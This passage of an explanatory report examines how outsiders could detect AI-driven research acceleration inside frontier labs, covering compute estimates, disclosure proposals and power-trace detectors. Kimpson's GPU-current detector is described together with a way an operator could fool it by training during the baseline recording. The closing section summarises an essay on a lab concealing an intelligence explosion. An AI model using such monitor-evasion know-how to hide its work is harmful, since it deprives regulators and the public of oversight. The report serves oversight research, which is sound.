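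ERCOT has also begun studying large projects in batches, and projects need land and financing to enter the first batch. *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Soos, 2026) explains that Governor Greg Abbott delayed the process in August 2026 by ordering audits of data centers before any could advance. Future totals should be more informative but won't be directly comparable with the old ones. A sharp drop might mean only that ERCOT had removed projects that were never likely to happen.

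### Capacity and consumption

A completed and connected data center does not always run at full power. Epoch AI reports that data centers typically average 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

Depending on the definition, the power capacity of Colossus 2 could reasonably be given as less than one gigawatt or more than two. In mid-May 2026, the site had about 1.3 gigawatts of temporary turbines and a permit for another 1.2 gigawatts of generators that did not yet exist. By mid-June, Epoch AI put its IT power at 946 MW, which implies about 1.3 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. If its average use was typical, it would have drawn between 0.8 and 1.1 gigawatts.

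An acceleration in research could raise a data center's electricity consumption without raising its capacity. If a lab found more work for its chips and average power draw rose from 60% to 80% of capacity, the site would consume a third more electricity without any new construction. Computation would probably increase by more than a third, because idle chips also draw power. Only people with access to the site's meter would see the change, and they could not tell from the meter alone whether the lab was doing more research or serving more customers.

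### Training and inference in a power trace

Power readings taken at short enough intervals can show differences between training and inference. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Inference responds to requests from many users, so its power use varies more randomly. These differences disappear in less frequent readings. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, notes that training looks like a large, steady industrial load in hourly data, even though its power use can fall from near the maximum to 20–25% of it within seconds.

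Measurements of a single chip give the clearest results. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces while it ran 17 language models, in both training and inference, and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. The most recognisable part of training was the optimizer update, when the chip adjusts the model's parameters.

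In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether an inspector could detect training without having examples of it. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU and taught a detector to recognize the permitted work, which was inference and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In continuous operation, it found all 188 bursts of training among periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

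The method depends on a recording that contains all of the permitted work and nothing else. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. An inspector would notice that failure. But if the operator secretly ran training during the recording, the detector could learn to treat training as permitted and later miss it, with no sign to the inspector that anything was wrong.

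Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examined whether a single meter for a whole data center could detect AI training, since putting a probe on every chip would be impractical. They simulated a data center's power use and searched it for the regular cycle that training produces, allowing the cycle's speed to drift. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Other equipment with a similar power cycle also triggered it.

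In the simulation, a single training run or inference workload took 90% of the AI power, with several small training jobs in the background. It therefore tests for one dominant run, whereas a research site might run hundreds of small experiments whose power fluctuations overlap. Real data could help, but *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), which provides measured power traces of inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), notes that such data are still limited. So far, the measurements come from individual chips or small systems, and the evidence for metering a whole facility comes from simulation.

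The operator of a data center can record such traces at any time. A utility could record them with a fast instrument at the site's substation, but its billing meter usually records totals over 15 minutes or longer, which would average out a one-second cycle. Batteries between the computers and the grid could also smooth the cycle, and Colossus 1 has about 120 MW of them. A government inspector would need legal authority to install a meter, and the single-chip method would require access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. Investors and independent researchers have no comparable access.

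Even with perfect power traces, an inspector would learn only part of what outsiders want to know. If a site's power use shifted from training toward inference, the lab might be running more research agents or serving more customers. Both are inference, often on the same models and chips, and none of these experiments tried to distinguish the two.

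## How labs divide compute between research and customers

An inspector who knows that a data center is running inference still has to find out whether it is for customers or for the lab itself. That depends on how much capacity the lab uses, at that site and elsewhere, and on how its managers divide it. Outsiders have usable estimates of the capacity, but their evidence about the division is limited to a few leaked totals and company filings. These sources separate research from customer use but don't separate internal inference from other research.

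### Who uses the chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much computing capacity five frontier labs were using at the end of 2025. The figures cover research, training and inference, regardless of who owns the chips.

| Lab | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
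| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its known data centers |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 36% of the world stock of 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists smaller developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements among the likely users of the rest. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that outsiders can't be sure which had more compute.

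SpaceX's rental deals show why it matters whether compute is counted by owner or by user. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI ran most of its work in the company's own data centers in Memphis. By May 2026, SpaceX had agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Applying the Colossus 1 deal to the table cuts SpaceXAI's capacity by almost half and raises Anthropic's by a quarter. This shift required no chip orders and would not be visible in satellite images of the site. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google, which probably owns more AI compute than any other company.

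Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, which makes each lab's compute harder to count. Anthropic pays for the chips used this way and records all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts them as Anthropic's. Until 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent chips at Microsoft and took only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch AI leaves them out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the effect of this choice at around 10–25% of a lab's total. There is a good case for leaving such chips out when studying research acceleration, because the lab may not be able to move them to research.

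### How Epoch AI estimates each lab's capacity

OpenAI is the only one of the five labs to have published its power capacity over several years, which reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert the power added each year into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI received the mix of models Nvidia was selling, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. A longer delay means fewer of the efficient Blackwell chips. Epoch AI also allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other overheads, in which case the same capacity would power fewer chips.

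As a check, Epoch AI made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It worked out the rate of spending at the end of each year and divided that rate by the price of renting an H100e.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| From power | 384,000 H100e | 1,740,000 H100e | 4.5 times |
| From spending | 506,000 H100e | 1,640,000 H100e | 3.2 times |

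The two methods give very similar estimates of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, but differ much more on how fast it had grown, which is what an outsider would compare with the trend. The error ranges for 2024 overlap, so the estimates are compatible. But an analyst who switched methods could report a large change in OpenAI's growth when nothing had happened at the company.

Epoch AI bases its estimate for Anthropic mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. As a competitor, OpenAI may be badly informed or have reasons to misstate the number, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It then assumes that about half the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are less efficient than the Nvidia and Google chips in the rest of the fleet. The result is about 865 H100e per megawatt.

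Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo puts its power at about 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, paid less for its chips or used different accounting. The 74% figure is supported by Epoch AI's estimate that the New Carlisle site had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, when Anthropic was also renting many other chips from Amazon and Google.

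DeepMind's total depends on how Google shares out its chips:

DeepMind's capacity = Google's working chips × (cloud share × DeepMind's part of cloud + internal share × DeepMind's part of the rest)

Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.42 million H100e in operation. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, so the estimate assigns 50% to cloud and 50% to internal use. DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half, mostly for running Google's Gemini models for businesses, and 57% of the internal half. Epoch AI acknowledges that these two percentages involve a lot of guesswork. Raising both by ten percentage points would give DeepMind another 340,000 H100e, more than all of Colossus 1.

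The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. Meta needs a lot of compute to choose the posts and advertisements its users see, and it doesn't publish how much is left for its frontier lab. Epoch AI estimates that roughly half is left, with a range from a third to four fifths. The evidence includes an industry analyst's model and offhand remarks on a podcast.

### Research, customers and final training runs

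The most detailed public split of a frontier lab's compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Assuming this meant two years, Epoch AI doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then combined training and research because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes them. This gave $5 billion for research and development (R&D) and about $2 billion for inference.

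The two-year assumption has little effect on the split. R&D took 74% of the total, and spreading the research cost over three years would raise R&D's share to 77%. A more serious weakness is that the documents dated from September, so their figures for the last quarter were projections.

Epoch AI also estimated how much of OpenAI's R&D compute spending went to the final training runs of the models it released. For GPT-4.5, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures together give a cost of $130 million and the high ones $1.2 billion, though neither extreme is likely. For all the released models combined, Epoch AI estimated about $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute.

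This estimate is compatible with Whitfill and Wu's ratio of three dollars of training for every dollar of research if most of what OpenAI calls training consists of trial runs and models that it never released.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. For most models, they estimated the cost of the final run from the amount of calculation it needed:

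cost = calculations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Speed is measured in calculations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose a model needs 10^24 calculations. On chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion calculations per second and a utilisation of 25%, training takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 15% utilisation, it would cost $3.7 million. Denain and Wu therefore drew both utilisation and the price per chip-hour from ranges and ran the calculation 50,000 times.

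| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on its video model Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%. These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips often sit idle between experiments or lose time to failed jobs.

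Final training runs use a small share of R&D compute, which limits what outsiders can learn from released models. Even an exact estimate of the compute used in GPT-4.5's final training run would leave about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute unexplained. Any increase in experiments or internal inference would be part of that 90%.

By 2025, OpenAI was dividing its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Half of its $16.3 billion in compute spending is about $8 billion, so R&D spending had grown by around 60% while inference spending had more than quadrupled. Although research's share of compute had fallen sharply, research had about 900,000 H100e by the end of the year, more than twice OpenAI's entire capacity 12 months earlier. A falling research share is therefore poor evidence that a lab's research is slowing, and a rising share could simply mean that sales were disappointing.

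Anthropic leaned more toward research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that it spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of 60% to 40%. The inference figure comes from $4.5 billion of revenue and a gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost 60% of revenue. This split is hard to update because press reports on Anthropic's 2026 filing give conflicting figures for its compute costs.

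Google publishes no such split, but Alphabet's accounts have a line for "Alphabet-level activities", most of which appears to be DeepMind's R&D. It was $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion of R&D expenses. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $5.4 billion, slightly less than the roughly $5.6 billion it would have reached at the previous year's growth rate, so there was no sign of a surge. The line also includes legal, personnel and philanthropic costs, and most of DeepMind's compute for customers is recorded elsewhere. Still, it is one of the few published figures that can be used to track a frontier lab's research budget from quarter to quarter.

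### Finding internal inference by subtraction

In principle, an outsider could work out a lab's internal inference by removing everything else from its capacity:

internal inference = capacity − customer inference − training and experiments − idle capacity

OpenAI is the best test case because its disclosures allow a rough estimate of how much of its compute budget goes to its researchers' use of AI. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the list prices outside developers pay. If OpenAI has 2,500 researchers and each uses this amount, their total use would be $6 million a day, or about $2.2 billion a year. That would be about 4% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

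Each step of this calculation could be wrong. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Share of the compute budget |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | 4.4% |
| 1,500 researchers | 2.6% |
| 4,000 researchers | 7.0% |
| Use on 250 working days, not all 365 | 3.0% |
| Compute costs half the list price | 2.2% |
| Compute budget running 30% above its average for the year | 3.4% |
| Average use 1.6 times the median | 6.9% |
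| Average use 6.3 times the median | 28% |

The number of researchers is a guess, and OpenAI calls anyone in its research organisation a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. List prices overstate the cost because they include a profit. Half the list price is a reasonable guess at the cost, since OpenAI's revenue and inference spending in 2024 implied a margin of around 50%. The budget is a yearly average, and spending that triples over the year would be about 30% above its average by mid-October.

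Treating the median as the mean makes the biggest difference. In August, when the median was $600 a day, OpenAI reported that the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Even if the bottom half used nothing, average use must have been at least $940, or 1.6 times the median. If use followed a lognormal curve, a common pattern in which a few people account for much of the total, the average would have been 6.3 times the median. Use was still very uneven in November, when top researchers were running up bills of $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

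These corrections partly cancel out. For example, the share would be 14% with the highest average and compute at half the list price. But the figures cover only coding agents, and omit a small part of their use. Labs also run models to write training data and grade other models' answers, which adds to internal inference.

Outsiders can't usefully estimate OpenAI's internal inference by subtracting other uses from total capacity, because Epoch AI's capacity estimate for the end of 2025 could be wrong by about a quarter in either direction. For example, if true capacity were 100 units, customers might use 48, training and experiments 38, and internal inference 4, with 10 idle. An outsider who knew all the other quantities exactly, but believed that capacity was 75 or 125, would calculate internal inference as −21 or 29. Even an internal share of 14% would be too small to distinguish from the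 error.

Outsiders don't know the other quantities exactly either. The usual estimate of customer inference is revenue multiplied by one minus the gross margin, and the margin is often leaked or guessed. For Anthropic in 2025, an error of ten percentage points in the margin would change the estimate by $450 million, or 6.6% of the company's cloud bill. That is more than all internal agent use in the original calculation for OpenAI.

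Compute for training and experiments is even harder to estimate. Published R&D totals probably already include the agents that researchers use, so subtracting them from total capacity also removes the internal inference an outsider is trying to measure. Avoiding this would require a separate figure for experiments. Outsiders can estimate the final training runs of released models, but those are a small part of R&D compute. Even a perfect estimate of capacity would therefore reveal only the sum of experiments and internal inference.

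The categories also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, so the chips spend much of their time on inference even though the purpose is training. When a research agent launches an experiment, the agent's reasoning counts as internal inference but the experiment does not. When a chip waits for a failed job to restart, one analyst might count the time as idle capacity and another as part of an experiment.

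Tracking changes instead of levels would remove any constant error, but the method would still be too imprecise. OpenAI's median researcher used four times as much AI in the November report as in mid-August. On the original assumptions, internal agent use rose from 1.1% to 4.4% of the budget. To detect that rise, an outsider would have had to track all other uses of compute to within about three percentage points, but the estimate of OpenAI's 2025 growth based on power is about 40% higher than the one based on spending.

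The method might work once internal use became very large. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) measures use at list prices, as the calculation above does. If internal use kept doubling every month from 4.4% of the budget, it would reach a quarter of the budget in two and a half months and all of it in four and a half, so growth has to slow soon. A lab that gave a quarter of its compute to research agents would probably have to take capacity from customers or experiments, or buy more. Outsiders might notice such a change, but they would still struggle to tell the agents' compute use from that of the experiments.

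### What labs could disclose

A lab could make this calculation unnecessary by disclosing the percentage of its compute that it uses for research. Labs already track their compute closely to control costs and to reserve hardware months ahead for large training runs. Chan and colleagues propose breaking this compute down into training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. The main work would be labeling each job, and they suggest using software to sort the jobs on a cluster and the logs of internal agents.

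The ratio of internal to customer inference would be the most useful number for outsiders, because ordinary growth should leave it about the same. In the example above, the ratio is 4 to 48, or 1 to 12. If internal inference quadrupled while customer inference doubled, it would become 1 to 6. A lab could publish this ratio without revealing its total capacity.

The ratio has its own confounders. It would rise if customers left, or if the lab took chips away from customers to please investors who wanted a better model. If a new model needed half as much compute for each task, internal inference could fall while agents did the same amount of research. Labs might also separate experiments from inference differently, so comparing a lab with its own past would be safer than comparing it with a rival.

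Chan and colleagues also propose tracking compute's share of the research budget, which they call the capital share:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

In 2025, OpenAI spent about $8 billion on compute out of $19 billion in total R&D expenses, which include staff and everything else, giving a capital share of 42%. If it spent another $2 billion on research agents and nothing else changed, the share would rise to 48% (10 ÷ 21). The share would rise by the same amount if OpenAI instead spent the $2 billion on an extra training run, or if the price of its existing compute went up by 25%.

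A breakdown of compute in chip-hours would separate these cases. Research agents would add chip-hours to internal inference, the training run would add them to training, and the higher price would leave the breakdown unchanged. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the two measures together. The capital share is easy to calculate from companies' existing accounts, and they rate it as moderately sensitive. The breakdown is more sensitive, because competitors could learn from it how much compute a lab has and how productively the lab uses it.

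Their solution is to let governments collect both measures in confidence and possibly publish only industry totals. Totals would protect the labs but make a change at any one lab harder to see. If a lab with a fifth of the industry's compute raised internal inference from 4% to 12% of its capacity while the other labs stayed at 4%, the industry figure would rise to only 5.6%.

The workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considered R&D spending more broadly. Toner and colleagues list as an indicator how a company divides its budget among staff, AI tools, agents, synthetic data, data collection and compute. They also suggest comparing how much compute goes to experiments designed mainly by people and how much to those designed mainly by AI, which could show how far managers trust the AI's judgment. This comparison would cover the experiments that subtraction leaves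 unexplained, but a lab would need to decide whether people or AI had mainly designed each one.

The workshop's summary gives spending a lower priority than three signs from inside companies that it marks as especially valuable: the size and sophistication of the tasks people delegate to AI, the pace of progress in AI research, and researchers' own views of what is happening. Toner and her co-authors warn that such signs may lag behind the automation they are supposed to measure. The breakdown of compute may lag less, because a lab has to assign chips to its agents before they can do any research.

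In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list questions for developers to answer. They count a model as internally deployed if it does work that shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. One question is what proportion of internal inference runs on internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication. Developers could measure this in calculations, chip-hours or tokens (the pieces of text that models process).

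That question would reveal which models a lab relies on, but not how much internal inference it runs. The proportion could stay the same even if all internal use grew tenfold. Other questions on the list come closer to measuring automation, such as how long models work without human guidance and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Adding the ratio of internal to customer inference would make the list more useful for detecting acceleration.

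Charnock and colleagues warn that if a lab published compute figures showing a large shift toward internal use, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own automation. They suggest that labs publish summaries or normalised figures and give the details to regulators, or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. A regulator might then learn of an acceleration that investors and rivals could not see.

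OpenAI has said that it and other companies should have to report publicly on their progress toward AI that improves itself. Its November report compared the costs of agent use and human labor, which is close to the idea behind the capital share. If OpenAI also published average use and the size of its research organisation, the calculation above would no longer need two of its largest guesses.

### What the rules require

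California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to send the state summaries of these assessments every quarter. The summaries must cover risk, but the law doesn't specify any figures for compute or agent use. SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers, so a whistleblower might reveal a hidden acceleration before it appeared in a summary.

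The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 7.1, a report on a model must describe how the developer has used it and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. A developer could apparently satisfy this by writing that its staff use the model for coding and experiments, without giving quantities. Charnock and colleagues found that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployment or what they should make public.

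The AI Act requires some disclosure of the compute used to train models. That figure would help outsiders estimate the compute used in final training runs, the part of R&D compute they already know most about. The Act may not cover a model while its developer uses it only internally and outside the EU, according to Toner and her co-authors.

Stricter rules could have drawbacks. Some workshop participants with government experience said that frontier labs were already willing to share information informally with agencies, and that legal requirements might lead company lawyers to restrict what staff could say. A fixed list of measures could also become outdated as research methods change. Toner and colleagues therefore include softer options, such as voluntary technical partnerships with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They also note that the government could use existing powers,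 including the Defense Production Act, to make companies share information privately.

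## What companies could hide or mislabel

Unless rules require labs to disclose how they use their compute, outsiders can only check a company's account against records, people and physical traces that it doesn't fully control. A company might conceal that a data center exists, who uses it, or for what purpose. At New Carlisle, outsiders can see the buildings and know that Anthropic uses the chips, but they can't tell how much of the work there is research.

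| What a company might conceal | Records that could contradict it | People who would know | Physical traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Chip sales, permits, utility records | Builders, suppliers, neighbours | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines, heat |
| User | Cloud contracts, the accounts of landlord and tenant | Some local officials, staff at both companies | Almost none |
| Purpose | The lab's internal logs | The lab's staff | Rapid power readings, which can separate training from inference |

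### Whether a facility exists

The most detailed work on hidden data centers is about how governments could verify an international agreement on AI. It assumes a state may be hiding the chips, which makes detection harder than when a company merely wants privacy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares AI facilities of several sizes with the ordinary sites they resemble.

| Capacity | Steady power use | Cooling equipment | Similar sites |
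|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 data centers worldwide, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 H100e | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | A number of data centers between the other two counts |
| 100 H100e | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 data centers, plus millions of other American businesses |

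A facility with 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers is unusual on a building that size, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A facility with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive equipment outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, based on a test in which a classifier found every one above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to fix the limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

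Electricity records also don't reliably identify AI data centers. A utility can easily detect a 10 MW load that hardly changes between day and night, but smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with a combined capacity of about 10.3 GW and individual sites of up to 500 MW. Even a very large, steady load is therefore only a reason to investigate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes inspecting such sites in person.

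A gigawatt site is much harder to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. At that rate, a gigawatt would supply more than 900,000 homes. Delivering that much power takes high-voltage lines and substations, or rows of generators. Free satellite images already show the lines that feed aluminium smelters with comparable needs. Builders also talk about their projects, and Stacie McDonald, who helps developers communicate with residents, called such a project the "worst kept secret ever" in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026).

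Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. It might then train one model across several such clusters, so a search for large buildings would miss the project. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward, since fewer than 20 fabrication plants are needed to make them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that custody records and whistleblowers can still expose a project split among small sites.

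Supply-chain records already show who owns most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. This is a loose upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, because it assumes that one owner has all the missing chips in one place.

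Deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) can't be ruled out, although the upper end would probably be difficult to conceal. Even 100,000 H100e would have been only about 6% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and building it would cost nearly $4 billion at Epoch AI's usual rate. A commercial lab has little reason to hide a site when it could do the same work in a publicly known data center.

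A site can be missing from public databases without being secret. In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The database's coverage has since tripled, largely because researchers kept looking for sites.

### Who uses it

Companies regularly conceal who is behind a data center while they plan it. A developer can buy land and apply for permits through a project company, a separate legal entity with an unfamiliar name, and can ask local officials and utilities to sign nondisclosure agreements. Quartz (2026) describes both practices as part of the standard method for acquiring data-center land in the United States.

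Meta's data center in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, is a well-documented case. Wisconsin Watch, a nonprofit newsroom, reconstructed the sequence in January 2026:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | The city's development corporation signed an NDA with Balloonist LLC that covered even the project's existence |
| July 2024 | The city council approved an agreement with a second company, Degas LLC |
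| November 2024 | The council created a special tax district to help fund the project |
| February 2025 | Officials announced a possible data center but did not name the company |
| April 2025 | A news report identified Meta as the likely developer |
| December 2025 | Meta confirmed its involvement |

The public learned of the project 14 months after the NDA, and Meta confirmed it ten months after that. The agendas and minutes of both council meetings omitted the words "data center", although the tax-district agreement contained them. Meta expects to open the site in 2027, so outsiders still knew its location and owner well before it could add any computing capacity.

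Other records can reveal a project's size while its owner remains secret. In Mason County, Kentucky, buyers offered a farmer $10 million for his land without naming the company they represented. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) found that the regional power cooperative's records described a new customer with a 2.2-gigawatt data-center load, due by 2031. In Pima County, Arizona, officials had signed an NDA for "Project Blue", but a leak and a one-page county memo identified Amazon Web Services as the company behind it.

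Public-records requests don't always work. Kentucky exempts records about where a business might locate if nobody has yet disclosed the business's interest, and a county there refused requests from both a resident and NBC News. NDAs often require local governments to release as little as the law allows and to warn the company first. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) reported that Google's agreement with a local water and sewer authority in Georgia contained pages of redactions.

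Companies have ordinary reasons for this secrecy. Developers want to keep competitors from learning their plans, and some designs contain trade secrets. GeekWire reported that Microsoft also cited security and the permitting process. According to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*, developers argue that NDAs help them comply with insider-trading rules. Secrecy for these reasons keeps the same information from outsiders as secrecy meant to hide research progress.

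Secrecy is almost useless as a warning sign. A Virginia study that Kainz cites found nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) in 25 of 31 localities with existing or proposed data centers, or 81%. Even if a lab whose research was accelerating were certain to use an NDA, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.24. Finding an NDA would then raise a 50% probability of acceleration to about 55%.

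Under public pressure, three companies announced in 2026 that they would stop using NDAs with local governments: Microsoft in March, Amazon in October and OpenAI in November. *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans* (Cooter, 2026) reports that Google and Meta also promised more openness. But Saxena notes that these pledges don't always cover partners and contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements between its partners and a state agency.

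Officials can also keep a project quiet without an NDA. In DeForest, Wisconsin, which had not signed one, village staff were discussing plans with the developer seven months before the public announcement. Crusoe, which is building the Abilene site, told Texas grid officials that local outreach typically starts after it has secured land and begun choosing contractors and arranging finance, the Texas Tribune reported. Dropping NDAs may therefore give outsiders less extra notice of a project than the pledges suggest.

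Even when a data center's owner is publicly known, its tenant may not be. A cloud company can rent the same building to a lab, a bank or several customers at once, and it will look the same from outside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google as the site's owner and "Google DeepMind (speculative)" as its user. The site has an estimated 199,000 H100 equivalents, about an eighth of the total Epoch AI thinks DeepMind was using at the end of 2025.

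Large tenancies are harder to keep secret for long because both companies have to account for the money. SpaceX, for example, disclosed its contract with Anthropic in an investor filing. Some labs also name their sites openly. OpenAI has joined a project that SB Energy is developing in southern Ohio and promised annual reports that include energy use. Those reports could show how heavily the site runs, but a yearly total would come too late and be too coarse to reveal a change lasting a few months.

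### What the chips are doing

A lab can conceal what its chips are doing without a project company or an NDA, because data centers that serve customers look the same as those that run research agents. This similarity is central to *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay about whether a company could hide an intelligence explosion, meaning a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they surpass people in every interesting field.

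The essay suggests that a lab might keep an intelligence explosion secret for fear that rivals would race harder, that a hostile state would steal the model, or that its own government would shut the lab down or take it over. Secrecy might also become easier if AI systems did most of the research, because fewer people would need to know about it and a company can monitor AI workers far more closely than human ones. It would also help that most of the data centers would already exist and that the acceleration might last only a few months. The essay concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible.

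It also raises objections to its own argument, including that a lab could not hide the enormous amount of computing and electricity involved. But the lab would not have to hide the data centers if everyone believed they were serving customers or doing ordinary research. A lab like OpenAI could move much of its existing research compute to agents without taking any from customers. The objection is stronger against an acceleration that lasts for years, particularly if compute is hard to replace and the lab has to keep adding capacity.

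Raising money is another possible obstacle, since investors like to see products and growing sales. The essay puts the cost of an intelligence explosion anywhere from $70 million to $2 trillion and uses $10–100 billion as its main case. It points out that private investors have funded projects of this size before, such as a $54 billion natural-gas development in Australia, and that a lab could keep selling weaker models. The full range is too wide to be much of an estimate, but funding is less of an obstacle now that the labs have grown. The main case would cost as much as Anthropic would spend on compute in three months to two and a half years at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

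A lab might also need customers to use its newest model, because their interactions help train the next one. Keeping the model internal for long would then put the lab at a disadvantage. In 2025, according to the essay, companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. Anthropic has since shown with Model 2 that a lab can use a model heavily without selling it.

Leaks are a more serious problem for a lab that wants secrecy. Hundreds of people would still be working there when an acceleration began, and they would notice if agents took over their experiments. The essay argues that the public might nevertheless dismiss an employee's warning as more AI hype. One commenter answered that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of a model doing research by itself or a large collection of internal messages. In another reply, someone conceded having underestimated how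 easily employees could make credible claims. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well, because these methods can test many kinds of claim. Foreign intelligence services might also find out, as the essay acknowledges, but they would have little reason to tell the public.

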